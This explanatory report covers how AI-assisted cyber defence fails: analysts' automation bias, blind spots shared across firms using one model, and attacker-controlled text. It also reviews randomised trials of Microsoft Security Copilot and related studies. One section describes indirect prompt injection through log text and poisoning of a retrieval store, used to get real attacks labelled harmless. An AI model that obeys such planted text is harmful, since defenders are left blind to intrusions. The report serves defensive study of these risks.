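# How AI-based cyber defence fails: automation bias, shared blind spots and manipulated security assistants

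## AI in security operations and three ways it can fail

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates signs of attack and responds to confirmed attacks. SOCs have long used machine learning to sort alerts. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have also adopted large language models, which can explain a log entry in plain English, summarise an incident or recommend a response. Some products also close alerts, or disconnect a computer from the network, without waiting for a person. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, with 36% using them as part of a defined workflow and 43% using them outside one.

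AI-based cyber defence can fail because people accept a plausible explanation without checking the evidence, because many organisations whose tools share a model miss the same attack, or because an attacker writes text that steers the tool. In each case, a person or a tool marks a real attack as harmless.

### From log line to closed case

Hubbard, writing for the security training organisation SANS Institute, divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. An invented case shows how one alert moves through these steps.

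At 02:14 a computer in an accounts department records that a word processor has started a script and that the script has contacted an internet address new to the firm. Each event is one line in a log, a record that security staff call telemetry. The computer forwards this telemetry to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects it from every machine and compares it with detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of tens to hundreds of billions of events a day in large companies. Word processors seldom need to start scripts, so the script launch matches a rule and the SIEM raises an alert.

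Alert triage is the initial decision whether to close that alert as harmless, investigate it or escalate it. In most large SOCs, a junior (Tier 1) analyst makes this decision, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attacks that raised no alert. In this case, the Tier 1 analyst sees that the accounts department runs a nightly macro that behaves in much the same way. If she thinks the macro triggered the alert, she closes it with the label "benign" and a line of explanation. If the address looks suspicious to her, she escalates the alert. Tier 2 then retrieves the login records, finds out what the script did, isolates the computer and closes the case as a confirmed incident.

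A classifier is a statistical model trained on past alerts and analysts' verdicts on them. Before any person sees a new alert, the classifier turns its features (its type, its timing, the importance of the machine) into a score. If the score is low enough, the 02:14 alert never reaches the queue. A security copilot, such as Microsoft Security Copilot, is a language-model assistant that classifies, summarises or advises during triage and investigation while a person decides. In the example, it would read the log lines and write a short paragraph stating that the alert looks like the accounts macro. A security agent is a language-model system that can also carry out the analyst's steps, such as querying the SIEM, looking up the address, closing the alert or isolating the computer.

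Many copilots and agents also search a retrieval store (a collection of documents, past cases and saved notes) and add what they find to the prompt before answering. They can therefore retrieve the analyst's "benign" label months later and use it as evidence about a similar alert.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found accounts of these arrangements in use among 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. One senior analyst described a language model that breaks down each alert for human review but is not allowed to act, and said average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another team lets the model handle noisy, low-impact alerts and sends only the outliers to a person. A security chief described a system that rates an incident's severity and isolates computers or disables accounts by itself. The researchers could not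 verify who these people were, and Reddit users probably take up new tools earlier than most.

### How far the tools act alone

In most SOCs, AI still cannot act without a person's approval. According to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals say that AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% say it can act with human approval, 13% say it can only recommend actions, and 2% say it has no role in decisions. Darktrace sells AI security products, and the answers vary by job. High autonomy was reported by 18% of chief information security officers but only 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work.

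*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 7% of organisations already using AI for security call their deployment fully autonomous. In the same survey, 37% of practitioners expressed confidence in AI triage with no human involved, and 30% in AI confirmation that a threat is real. Nath and colleagues found only five Reddit posts that described full autonomy in their dataset, which ends in September 2025. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications and concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

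The 14% may still understate how often software makes the final decision. Darktrace's question is about taking action, and a filter that drops an alert before anyone sees it takes no visible action. "Human approval" also covers both the analyst who reopens the raw log and the one who clicks a button forty times an hour. Analysts also seem to dislike this division of work. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 of them and found that they favoured either wholly human or wholly automated handling over a mix of the two.

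### Why a missed attack is hard to notice

A false positive is a harmless event that the system flags as an attack. It wastes an analyst's time, but she finds out, usually within minutes. A false negative is a real attack that the system judges harmless. It usually produces no feedback, because the alert leaves the queue and nobody reopens it. The SOC discovers the error only if the intruder triggers another alarm, a user complains or someone goes looking. In Crowley's survey, 86% of SOCs respond to alerts from endpoint security software, 77% to reports from users and 63% to evidence from proactive hunting, but an intruder who stays quiet may trigger none of these.

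The rarity of real attacks makes a filter's mistakes harder to catch. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a million alerts contain 100 that matter, and a filter that closed them all would be right 99.99% of the time. Suppose a better tool wrongly closes 5 of the 100. A supervisor who re-examined 1,000 closed alerts at random would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the five.

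The same arithmetic applies to what analysts learn from experience. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. If 0.01% of those are real, one real alert arrives about every three days. A tool that mislabels 5% of the real alerts as harmless then gives the whole team one dangerous verdict in a little over two months. Every other time, accepting "harmless" was correct or at worst wasted some time.

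Managers could look for the attacks their tools miss, but few measure them. Bromiley found that 25% of organisations track recall, the share of real threats that the tool caught, while 45% track savings of time and money. Recall is hard to measure because it requires a count of the attacks nobody found, which in practice means planting test attacks or reinvestigating closed alerts. Incident counts, the most common SOC metric for ten years running in Crowley's surveys, leave out undetected attacks.

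Wrongly closing one alert can also cause later ones to be missed. Where a SOC feeds its analysts' verdicts back into its filters, a mistaken "benign" verdict trains the classifier to suppress the next alert of that type. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such loops can produce "suppression drift" and blind spots that an attacker controls. They say a filter should remove as many alerts as possible while keeping false negatives under a fixed ceiling, typically 2% in production systems. A SOC must measure its false negatives to know whether it is under that ceiling.

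### Three failures with different causes

Suppose that the 02:14 alert was a real intrusion and that the copilot has called it the accounts macro.

The analyst may read the tidy paragraph, find it sensible and close the alert without opening the log. This is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it persists even when users have contradictory information in front of them. Its most routine form is rubber-stamping, where the analyst approves the verdict without examining any evidence. The cause is how people rely on the tool, and the analyst can usually reach the information that would correct the error with one click.

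Suppose that 200 firms use the same copilot and the same intruder attacks each of them. If the copilot mistakes the intrusion for a macro at one firm, it will probably do so at the others. A correlated blind spot is an attack that many defenders miss together because their tools make the same error. It is the characteristic risk of a monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same product, model or component. If two firms' tools each miss 5% of attacks, both firms will miss 0.25% of attacks when the errors are independent and 5% when they are identical. Each firm's own miss rate is 5% in either case, so neither can detect the problem from its own miss rate. How often different language models make the same errors has to be measured.

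In the remaining case, the intruder caused the mistake deliberately. Logs are full of text that outsiders can influence, such as file names, email subjects and web requests, and a language model reads that text in the same stream as its instructions. Indirect prompt injection means placing text in data that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Poisoning means planting false or manipulative content in data that a model will learn from or look up, such as a fake past case in the retrieval store. Attackers can use either method for alert suppression, which means causing a real attack to be labelled harmless, left out of a summary or closed. In experiments, text hidden in logs has produced this result.

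The causes matter because a remedy for one failure does not fix the others. Better training for analysts does not help when an AI agent closes an alert overnight without human review. Adding a second model from another vendor may prevent a shared error, but it does not help if the analyst reads neither output closely. The failures also make each other worse, since a false explanation planted by an attacker is most likely to succeed when the analyst has stopped checking the assistant's output.

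### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

The concept of automation bias predates language models by decades and comes largely from aviation. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 articles on SOC automation and bases its account of human behaviour on this older research. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They described automation bias as using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information, and distinguished omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst never looks at a suppressed alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when an analyst closes an alert because the copilot wrongly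 called it benign.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but imperfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully valid instruments. An aid with a good record can therefore make a person and machine together perform worse than the person alone, at least on some tasks.

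A related idea is complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely once they expect it to work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both and found that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. Analysts in a SOC with thousands of alerts a day face just this kind of competition for their attention. In a companion review, *Humans and Automation*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) note that security analysts have said they missed, ignored and failed to act on critical alerts.

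Tilbury and Flowerday recommend disclosing a SOC tool's track record, its confidence in each recommendation and the reasons for its advice. Giving reasons is less straightforward with language models. Cockpit aids gave a light or a short message, but a security copilot gives fluent reasons whether or not its verdict is right, and analysts may accept those reasons instead of making the check they were meant to support.

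### An illustrative calculation with 1,000 attacks

Over-reliance on a tool does not by itself make the tool harmful. In an invented example, an organisation faces 1,000 real attacks a year, and its model wrongly labels 50 of them (5%) as harmless. An analyst who accepted every label would miss those 50, but would miss 150 (15%) working without the model.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
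| Analyst without the model | 150 |
| Model closes alerts automatically | 50 |
| Analyst accepts 90% of the wrong verdicts | 45 |
| Analyst accepts 50% of the wrong verdicts | 25 |

Each figure for the model is the number of attacks multiplied by the model's miss rate and by the share of its wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts. An analyst who accepts 90% of the wrong verdicts is close to rubber-stamping, since she catches only 5 of the 50 attacks the model mislabels, but she still misses 105 fewer attacks than she would alone. Whether a study reports the benefit or the shortfall depends on whether it compares her with an unaided analyst or with one who checks properly. If she judged those 50 attacks as well as she judges alerts on her own, she would miss only 7 or 8 of them. This assumes that the attacks the model mislabels are no harder for people than other attacks, which may well be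 false.

The table also assumes that the analyst never dismisses an attack that the model correctly flagged. If she dismissed 2% of those 950 attacks, she would miss 19 more, raising the total from 45 to 64. The conclusion depends above all on the model being better than the analyst to begin with. At 90% acceptance, the advantage disappears once the model's miss rate reaches about 17%. Microsoft's randomised trials of Security Copilot reported gains in accuracy, though Microsoft was testing its own product.

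An attacker has a strong reason to push the miss rate that high. The 5% is an average over attacks by attackers who were not trying to influence the model. If hostile text raised the miss rate to 40%, the same analyst with the same habits would miss 360 attacks, more than twice as many as she would miss without the tool.

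## Microsoft's randomised trials of Security Copilot

The strongest evidence that security assistants help comes from Microsoft, which sells one. Since late 2023, its economists have run a series of randomised controlled trials. Because chance decides who gets the tool, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the tool and not from the kind of people who choose to use it. Participants with the tool were usually faster and more accurate. But only one trial, on phishing emails, included planted wrong verdicts and measured how many people accepted them.

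### Novices and professionals

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 149 security novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals over the following winter. Participants logged into a copy of Microsoft's Defender software that contained traces of two staged attacks, a ransomware intrusion and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. Half of them, chosen at random, also had Copilot.

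Participants had four tasks. They wrote a summary of an incident, then answered three sets of multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response. Each set was worth five points. To score the summaries, Microsoft's experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many each summary contained.

| Average score | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
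|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary (of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Novices using Security Copilot scored 35% higher on the questions than novices without it, and slightly higher than unaided professionals. Copilot raised professionals' scores by 7%, with nearly all of the gain on the scripts. It made little difference to their scores on the incident facts and the response.

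The researchers adjusted completion times for score because many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed, which made their raw times misleadingly short. They used the relationship between time and score in the group without Copilot to estimate how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's score, then compared this estimate with the Copilot group's actual time. By this measure, Copilot saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%. But professionals took 26% longer with Copilot on the response task. This was the shortest of the four tasks, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

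The summaries are the least useful evidence of whether participants checked Copilot's output. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary, and the grading model did not check for unsupported claims, so someone who pasted an invented detail without reading it lost no content marks. Edelman and colleagues also caution that the tasks matched Copilot's abilities more closely than real work would.

Novices believed that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but they finished only 5 minutes sooner than those without it. Some of that gap reflects the people who gave up. Still, users seem to be poor judges of how much the tool helps them.

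### IT and identity administrators

Microsoft has since run similar trials on people who manage accounts and devices. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers problems such as working out why a user could not sign in. Those with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate than those without it and, at equal accuracy, 29.8% faster. They did best on open-ended questions, where they reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts. On plain multiple-choice questions, they were slower, and their 12% gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

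Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that suggests changes to the rules on who may log in to what, and from where. Their 162 identity administrators were 48% more accurate and 43% faster with the agent. The largest gain was in spotting which standard protections an organisation lacked, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Microsoft's marketing presents this as "up to 204%" more accurate. A score of 0.46 still means many missed gaps, false alarms or both. The paper does not show whether the agent or the administrators made those errors, and it lists over-reliance among the things the trial did not measure.

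### Why average accuracy cannot reveal rubber-stamping

Suppose a tool answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. An analyst who copies every answer scores 90. A second analyst who corrects five of the tool's ten mistakes, but wrongly overrules five of its correct answers, also scores 90. If both would have scored 80 without the tool, a trial would measure the same 10-point gain for each, even though only the second analyst caught any of the tool's mistakes.

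A researcher can tell them apart only by knowing when the tool was wrong and what each person did then. The trials above don't report this. They show that access to the tool raised average performance on these tasks among people who were mostly new to it, but this could have happened with almost any amount of checking of the tool's output.

### The phishing trial

Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and most of the emails they report are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads each reported email, labels it malicious or harmless and writes a short justification. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 outside security analysts, who each sorted a queue of 25 emails. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which expert graders judged malicious.

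Chance put each analyst in one of three groups:

- 52 worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 had their emails in that same order, but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes to study. He reversed the verdict on selected emails and attached a justification taken from a similar email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message might carry the reasoning written for a genuine one. He made sure the borrowed text did not plainly contradict the email it was attached to.

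Each queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four malicious, 19 harmless), one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. The agent therefore appeared to catch four of the five malicious emails, which Bono describes as close to the rate Microsoft measured internally on large random samples. He told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "harmless" verdicts were correct.

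### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. Nobody in the trial worked in the way this figure describes. In the product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Bono reproduced that arrangement on paper by taking the second group's results on the emails that the agent had flagged and leaving out the others. His formula can be rearranged as three ratios:

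gain = (π ÷ p) × (a ÷ c) × (T꜀ ÷ Tₐ)

Here π is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and p is the malicious share of the unfiltered queue. Analysts recognise a fraction a of malicious emails with the agent and a fraction c without it. Tₐ and T꜀ are the average times they spend per email with and without the agent.

For the 6.5-fold gain, Bono assumed a faultless agent, so π is 1, while p is about 0.12. This makes the first ratio about 8.5, before counting any change in analysts' accuracy or speed. Analysts with the agent also recognised slightly more of the malicious emails, but they spent longer on each email, so the total gain was 6.5. When Bono assumed that the agent made the errors he had planted, the gain fell to 5.0, and when he also assumed that 20% of emails were malicious, it fell to 3.1. He attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to hiding the "harmless" emails and 17% to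 the verdicts and explanations.

The formula is a reasonable measure of productivity, but it does not account for attacks that the agent misses (false negatives). An agent that wrongly closed half of all malicious emails would get the same score as one that closed none, provided its "malicious" verdicts were equally reliable.

The reported 77% gain in verdict accuracy is a gain in F1 score, which accounts for missed attacks because it combines precision (the share of emails called malicious that are) with recall (the share of malicious emails caught). Unaided analysts had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.53. With the faultless agent, the figures were 1.00, 0.88 and 0.93. Precision had to be perfect, since an analyst who sees only malicious emails cannot raise a false alarm. F1 would have reached about 0.88 even if recall had stayed at 0.79, so most of the gain comes from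 fewer false alarms.

Recall was 0.70 for analysts using Copilot with the planted error rate and 0.79 for unaided analysts. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce, and concludes that the productivity gains imply no loss of protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate lies outside the band of 3 points either way that he gave as an example of an acceptable difference in his research question, and groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a difference of this size.

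Microsoft's publicity left out most of the conditions. Pinkston (2025) announced in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", without the words "per minute". *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a Microsoft marketing e-book, described the same result as "up to 550% faster" detection of malicious email.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

Bono states that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". This claim covers only malicious verdicts. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent when they could see its verdict and when they could not.

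| Agent's verdict | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
| "Harmless", correct | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| "Harmless", wrong | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the verdicts had no effect.)

For "malicious" verdicts, where a mistake lets no attack through, the differences are small enough to be chance, but the evidence is weaker than Bono's phrase suggests. Each analyst saw only one such error, so the comparison is roughly 30 of 56 people against 25 of 52. A rough calculation from those counts puts the difference in acceptance between 13 points lower and 24 points higher.

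The agent's false "harmless" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to pass a planted phishing email as harmless, an error that leaves an attack undetected. About 26 of 56 analysts who saw the verdict made this error, compared with about 9 of 52 who worked without the agent.

The agent's verdicts also made analysts less suspicious of emails that were harmless. Among emails the agent labelled harmless, unaided analysts judged 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones to be malicious. Analysts who saw the label judged 54% and 14% to be malicious. Both rates fell by a similar amount, as one would expect if analysts had become more willing to call an email harmless but no better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

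Some of this reliance was sensible rather than automation bias, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were right. For every 20 emails judged harmless, analysts who saw the verdicts cleared about four more harmless emails than unaided analysts and caught 0.29 fewer malicious ones. The verdicts therefore improved decisions unless missing a phishing email is worse than about 14 false alarms, and many security managers would say it is much worse.

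Analysts in the trial earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email, and their pay depended on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy. Accepting all 25 verdicts without checking them would have scored 35 points out of 40. The published percentages imply an average of about 33 for analysts who saw the verdicts and 29 for those who did not. Accepting every verdict would have paid well, so it's to the analysts' credit that more than half still caught the planted attack. But because of the same incentive, the 46% miss rate may not hold in workplaces that reward analysts differently.

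The order of the emails also complicates the comparison. Analysts with the agent saw the mislabelled phishing email among 19 harmless ones in a row of 20, while unaided analysts saw their emails in random order. A long run of harmless emails may make analysts less attentive, regardless of how the agent labels them. Data from the 59 analysts who had the same order without the agent's verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison of behaviour leaves them out.

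The same problem affects his finding that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes against 1.9, which he takes as a sign that they put their attention where it was needed. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match the total for the queue only as minutes.) These analysts met most of their malicious emails among the first five emails in the queue, when they were still learning the task, and Bono and Xu had seen Copilot users spend far longer on the first of four similar questions than on the rest. Analysts with the agent spent less time on harmless emails, 1.8 minutes against 2.4, but this difference could be due to chance.

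### Closing "harmless" emails without review

Bono concludes from the figures on "harmless" verdicts that the agent should close emails it calls harmless without showing them to analysts. If analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, reviewing the emails wastes their time.

Based on the trial's figures, analysts who read only the emails the agent flags would miss malicious emails they could have caught. Out of 100 malicious emails, an agent that catches 80% flags 80, and analysts confirm about 70 of those. If they also read the emails the agent called harmless, they would find about 11 of the 20 malicious ones it missed, even with its verdicts swaying them. That would bring the total to about 81, roughly what analysts catch with no agent.

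But finding those extra phishing emails takes a lot of analysts' time. Out of 1,000 reported emails at the trial's base rate, the agent would label about 880 harmless. At 1.8 minutes each, analysts would need about 26 hours to check them and would find about 13 phishing emails. Bono's position is defensible for an organisation that cannot spare two hours per email found, or that would otherwise leave most reports unread. It is harder to reconcile with the 2% ceiling on false negatives that Ndichu and colleagues give as typical for production filters, since an agent with 80% recall wrongly closes 20% of phishing reports. Bono tested a version from before the general release and expected later ones to be more accurate.

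By May 2026 Microsoft had renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, including signs of password guessing and of tools that give an intruder remote control. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. The phishing trial did not cover account or cloud alerts. The trial's planted mistakes also came from emails that the agent had originally classified correctly, whereas the attacks that an agent misses in actual use are probably harder for people to recognise too.

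### From one session to daily work

Analysts in the phishing trial spent just under an hour on their queue, and one in every 20 "harmless" verdicts they saw was wrong. Someone who works with a tool for a year may see hundreds of correct verdicts between mistakes, and one session cannot show how checking habits change over that time. Each analyst also saw only one planted error of each kind, so Bono could not tell whether analysts grew more careful after catching one. Other researchers have run experiments that vary the wrong advice itself.

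Microsoft also has non-randomised data from longer use. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, across 95,522 security incidents. There was no clear difference in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The researchers warn that something other than Copilot may explain the gain, such as a bigger budget that paid for both the tool and more analysts.

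Their measure is the time from when an analyst opens an incident to when it is marked resolved. An analyst can shorten that time by understanding the incident sooner or by simply accepting Copilot's summary and closing the case. The data do not show which closures were correct. Microsoft's e-book cites a 68% fall in the probability that an incident is reopened as evidence that teams are "getting it right the first time". That fall could mean that analysts made fewer mistakes or that fewer of their mistakes were discovered.

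## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

In Microsoft's phishing trial, Bono planted the wrong verdicts himself. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, let two language models make their own mistakes and recorded what people did with them. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, recruited 58 non-experts, 34 to sort emails and 24 to look for intrusions in network traffic. (A few people did both.)

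### The CSIRO study

The participants in the phishing group came from a mix of academic and office jobs. Each person judged six emails, three alone and three with a chat assistant that ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023. They were randomly assigned to use the assistant for either the first three emails or the last three.

The intrusion group were computer scientists who studied or researched security but had never done this kind of detection work. Each judged two samples of traffic alone and then two with GPT-4, which could also analyse a file of past traffic. Because they all worked alone first, practice may explain some of their improvement.

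Participants could ask the assistant anything and then revise their verdict. In pilot runs, the models tended to agree with whatever the person already believed, so the researchers instructed both assistants to reach their own conclusions and point to the evidence. They also told GPT-4 to treat every sample as an intrusion unless the evidence showed otherwise.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
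|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | People alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Phishing | Model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Phishing | People with the model | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion | People alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Intrusion | Model alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Intrusion | People with the model | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, people with a model had a higher F1 score than people alone or the model alone. Llama 2 flagged every phishing email but also many legitimate ones, and people overruled some of those false alarms. GPT-4 alone missed half the intrusions, despite its instructions, and people alone missed about 41%. People working with GPT-4 missed 25%, which suggests that the two tended to miss different intrusions.

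These gains are based on very few decisions. The published rates match 18 of 24 intrusions caught with GPT-4 and 24 of 41 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The phishing gains are even smaller. Tariq and colleagues also report that people who started with the assistant kept improving when they later worked alone, and suggest that it taught them something. But scores rose through the session whether people used the assistant first or second, so the improvement may just come from practice.

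### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Because participants formed a view before taking the assistant's advice, the researchers could count how often the advice changed it.

| What the participant did | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

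People gave up a right answer after wrong advice in about 3% of the phishing group's 102 decisions with the model and about 10% of the intrusion group's 48. Those rates look low partly because the models were rarely plainly wrong. In the intrusion task, 56% of GPT-4's replies were correct, 31% were inconclusive and 13%, or six or seven replies, were wrong. People gave up five right answers in that task. If each followed a different wrong reply, most of GPT-4's mistakes led someone to abandon a correct verdict. In the phishing task, about 12 of Llama 2's 138 replies were wrong, and people gave up three right answers.

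The numbers are very small, but the difference between the tasks is plausible. Most people can reread an email and judge whether the assistant's reasons fit it. It is much harder for a newcomer to do this with a row of connection counts and port numbers. Even so, one participant in the intrusion task rejected bad advice after reading it closely. GPT-4 had called a sample normal while listing values in it that looked somewhat suspicious, so the participant noticed the conflict and kept the original verdict.

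People also lost accuracy by trusting the assistant too little. The published scores imply that people gave 11 wrong verdicts in the intrusion task with GPT-4's help. The five right answers they abandoned and the six wrong ones they kept would account for all 11. A warning that made everyone more sceptical of the assistant might have stopped people from abandoning some of the right answers, but it would probably also have led them to keep more wrong ones.

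### Tone and confidence

The researchers also coded how definite each reply sounded. They counted "I can confidently say this is not a phishing email" as definite, but not a reply that the question could not be settled from the data. About half of the phishing replies were definite.

People were more likely to follow definite replies than tentative ones. In the researchers' statistical model, definite wording multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 4.8 (log-odds coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). If people followed half of the tentative replies, for example, they would follow about 83% of the definite ones. Tariq and colleagues say that this held even when the confident reply was wrong, and that people sometimes ignored correct replies that sounded cautious.

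The researchers observed the tone of the replies but did not vary it. A model probably sounds surer about an obvious email, which the person would have judged the same way without help, so the figure may overstate the effect of wording alone. A cleaner test would randomly assign definite or tentative wording to the same verdict. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* offers some support for an effect of wording. It put people in a simulated SOC with an AI triage tool and found that small changes in how the tool phrased its explanations, and in how often it raised high-confidence alerts, pushed them towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

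Participants in the CSIRO study disliked hedging. One complained that the assistant's advice came down to "it might be or it might not be", and another had to keep asking questions because GPT-4's answers were only that the data "could" show an intrusion. If a vendor responds by making the assistant sound more decisive, its wrong verdicts may also become more persuasive. Tariq and colleagues recommend that the tool display the probability that its verdict is right. That helps only if someone has checked those probabilities against real outcomes, so that verdicts given at 90% are right about nine times in ten.

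### Focus groups with 21 students

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, covered a wider range of security work with even fewer people. They ran two focus groups of master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. Both groups did two easy, two medium and two hard tasks based on the topics of a basic professional certificate.

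The models helped most with routine work. For one legitimate email, 18% of the unaided students and 88% of those with a model correctly said it was not phishing. Students with a model also ranked passwords by strength more accurately. They consistently answered the medium multiple-choice questions correctly, though the unaided group also did well on these.

In the hard tasks, students had to match defences to threats. Those with a model made some better matches than those without, but they often assigned redundancy (spare systems and copies of data) to stealthy long-term intruders and to attacks on unknown software flaws, where it gives little protection. On another hard question, several of them chose automated response or decoy systems when the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations.

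Pekaric and colleagues think that fluent suggestions hid a lack of understanding and that students accepted them. They may well be right, but the paper compares the students' answers without matching them to the suggestions each student received, so some of the errors could be the students' own. Students also chose when to consult a model, and some skipped it on certain medium tasks, so the better answers from those who did consult one may partly reflect differences between the students.

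The model users' answers also resembled each other more. Nine in ten proposed multi-factor login and password managers. The unaided students' answers were less thorough and more varied, but included practical ideas missing from the other group's, such as fingerprint login. A second opinion from a colleague is less useful if both people consult similar models.

The researchers also measured psychological resilience with a standard six-statement questionnaire about recovering from stress. Among students with a model, resilience and accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Among unaided students it was 0.49, which chance could explain in a group of 11. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people question a model's output and adapt it, while less resilient people defer to it.

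The data support little of that. Resilience scores can run from 6 to 30, but among the ten students with a model they had a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the correlation depends on differences of a point or two. In groups this small, the gap between 0.86 and 0.49 could be due to chance. On the hard tasks, where wrong suggestions were the main worry, the correlation among model users fell to 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero. The study gives researchers a reason to test resilience in a larger group, but it doesn't justify choosing SOC analysts by their resilience scores.

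### Why a fluent explanation can increase deference

The CSIRO participants and Pekaric's students got reasons along with verdicts, so neither study shows what the reasons added. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested verdicts with and without reasons, though outside security. It used 48 entries from a health innovation competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. The 72 experts and 156 community volunteers who decided whether entries met a minimum standard were randomly assigned to work alone, to see GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or to see the recommendation with a written rationale.

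Screeners who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. People followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale on criteria that called for judgement, but the rationale made no difference on factual criteria. Experts were swayed as easily as non-experts.

The extra deference did not improve their decisions. A later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions and found that rationales produced no better choices than bare recommendations. It also found signs that rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the newest version is firmer, finding that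 rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections, in which screeners turned down ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

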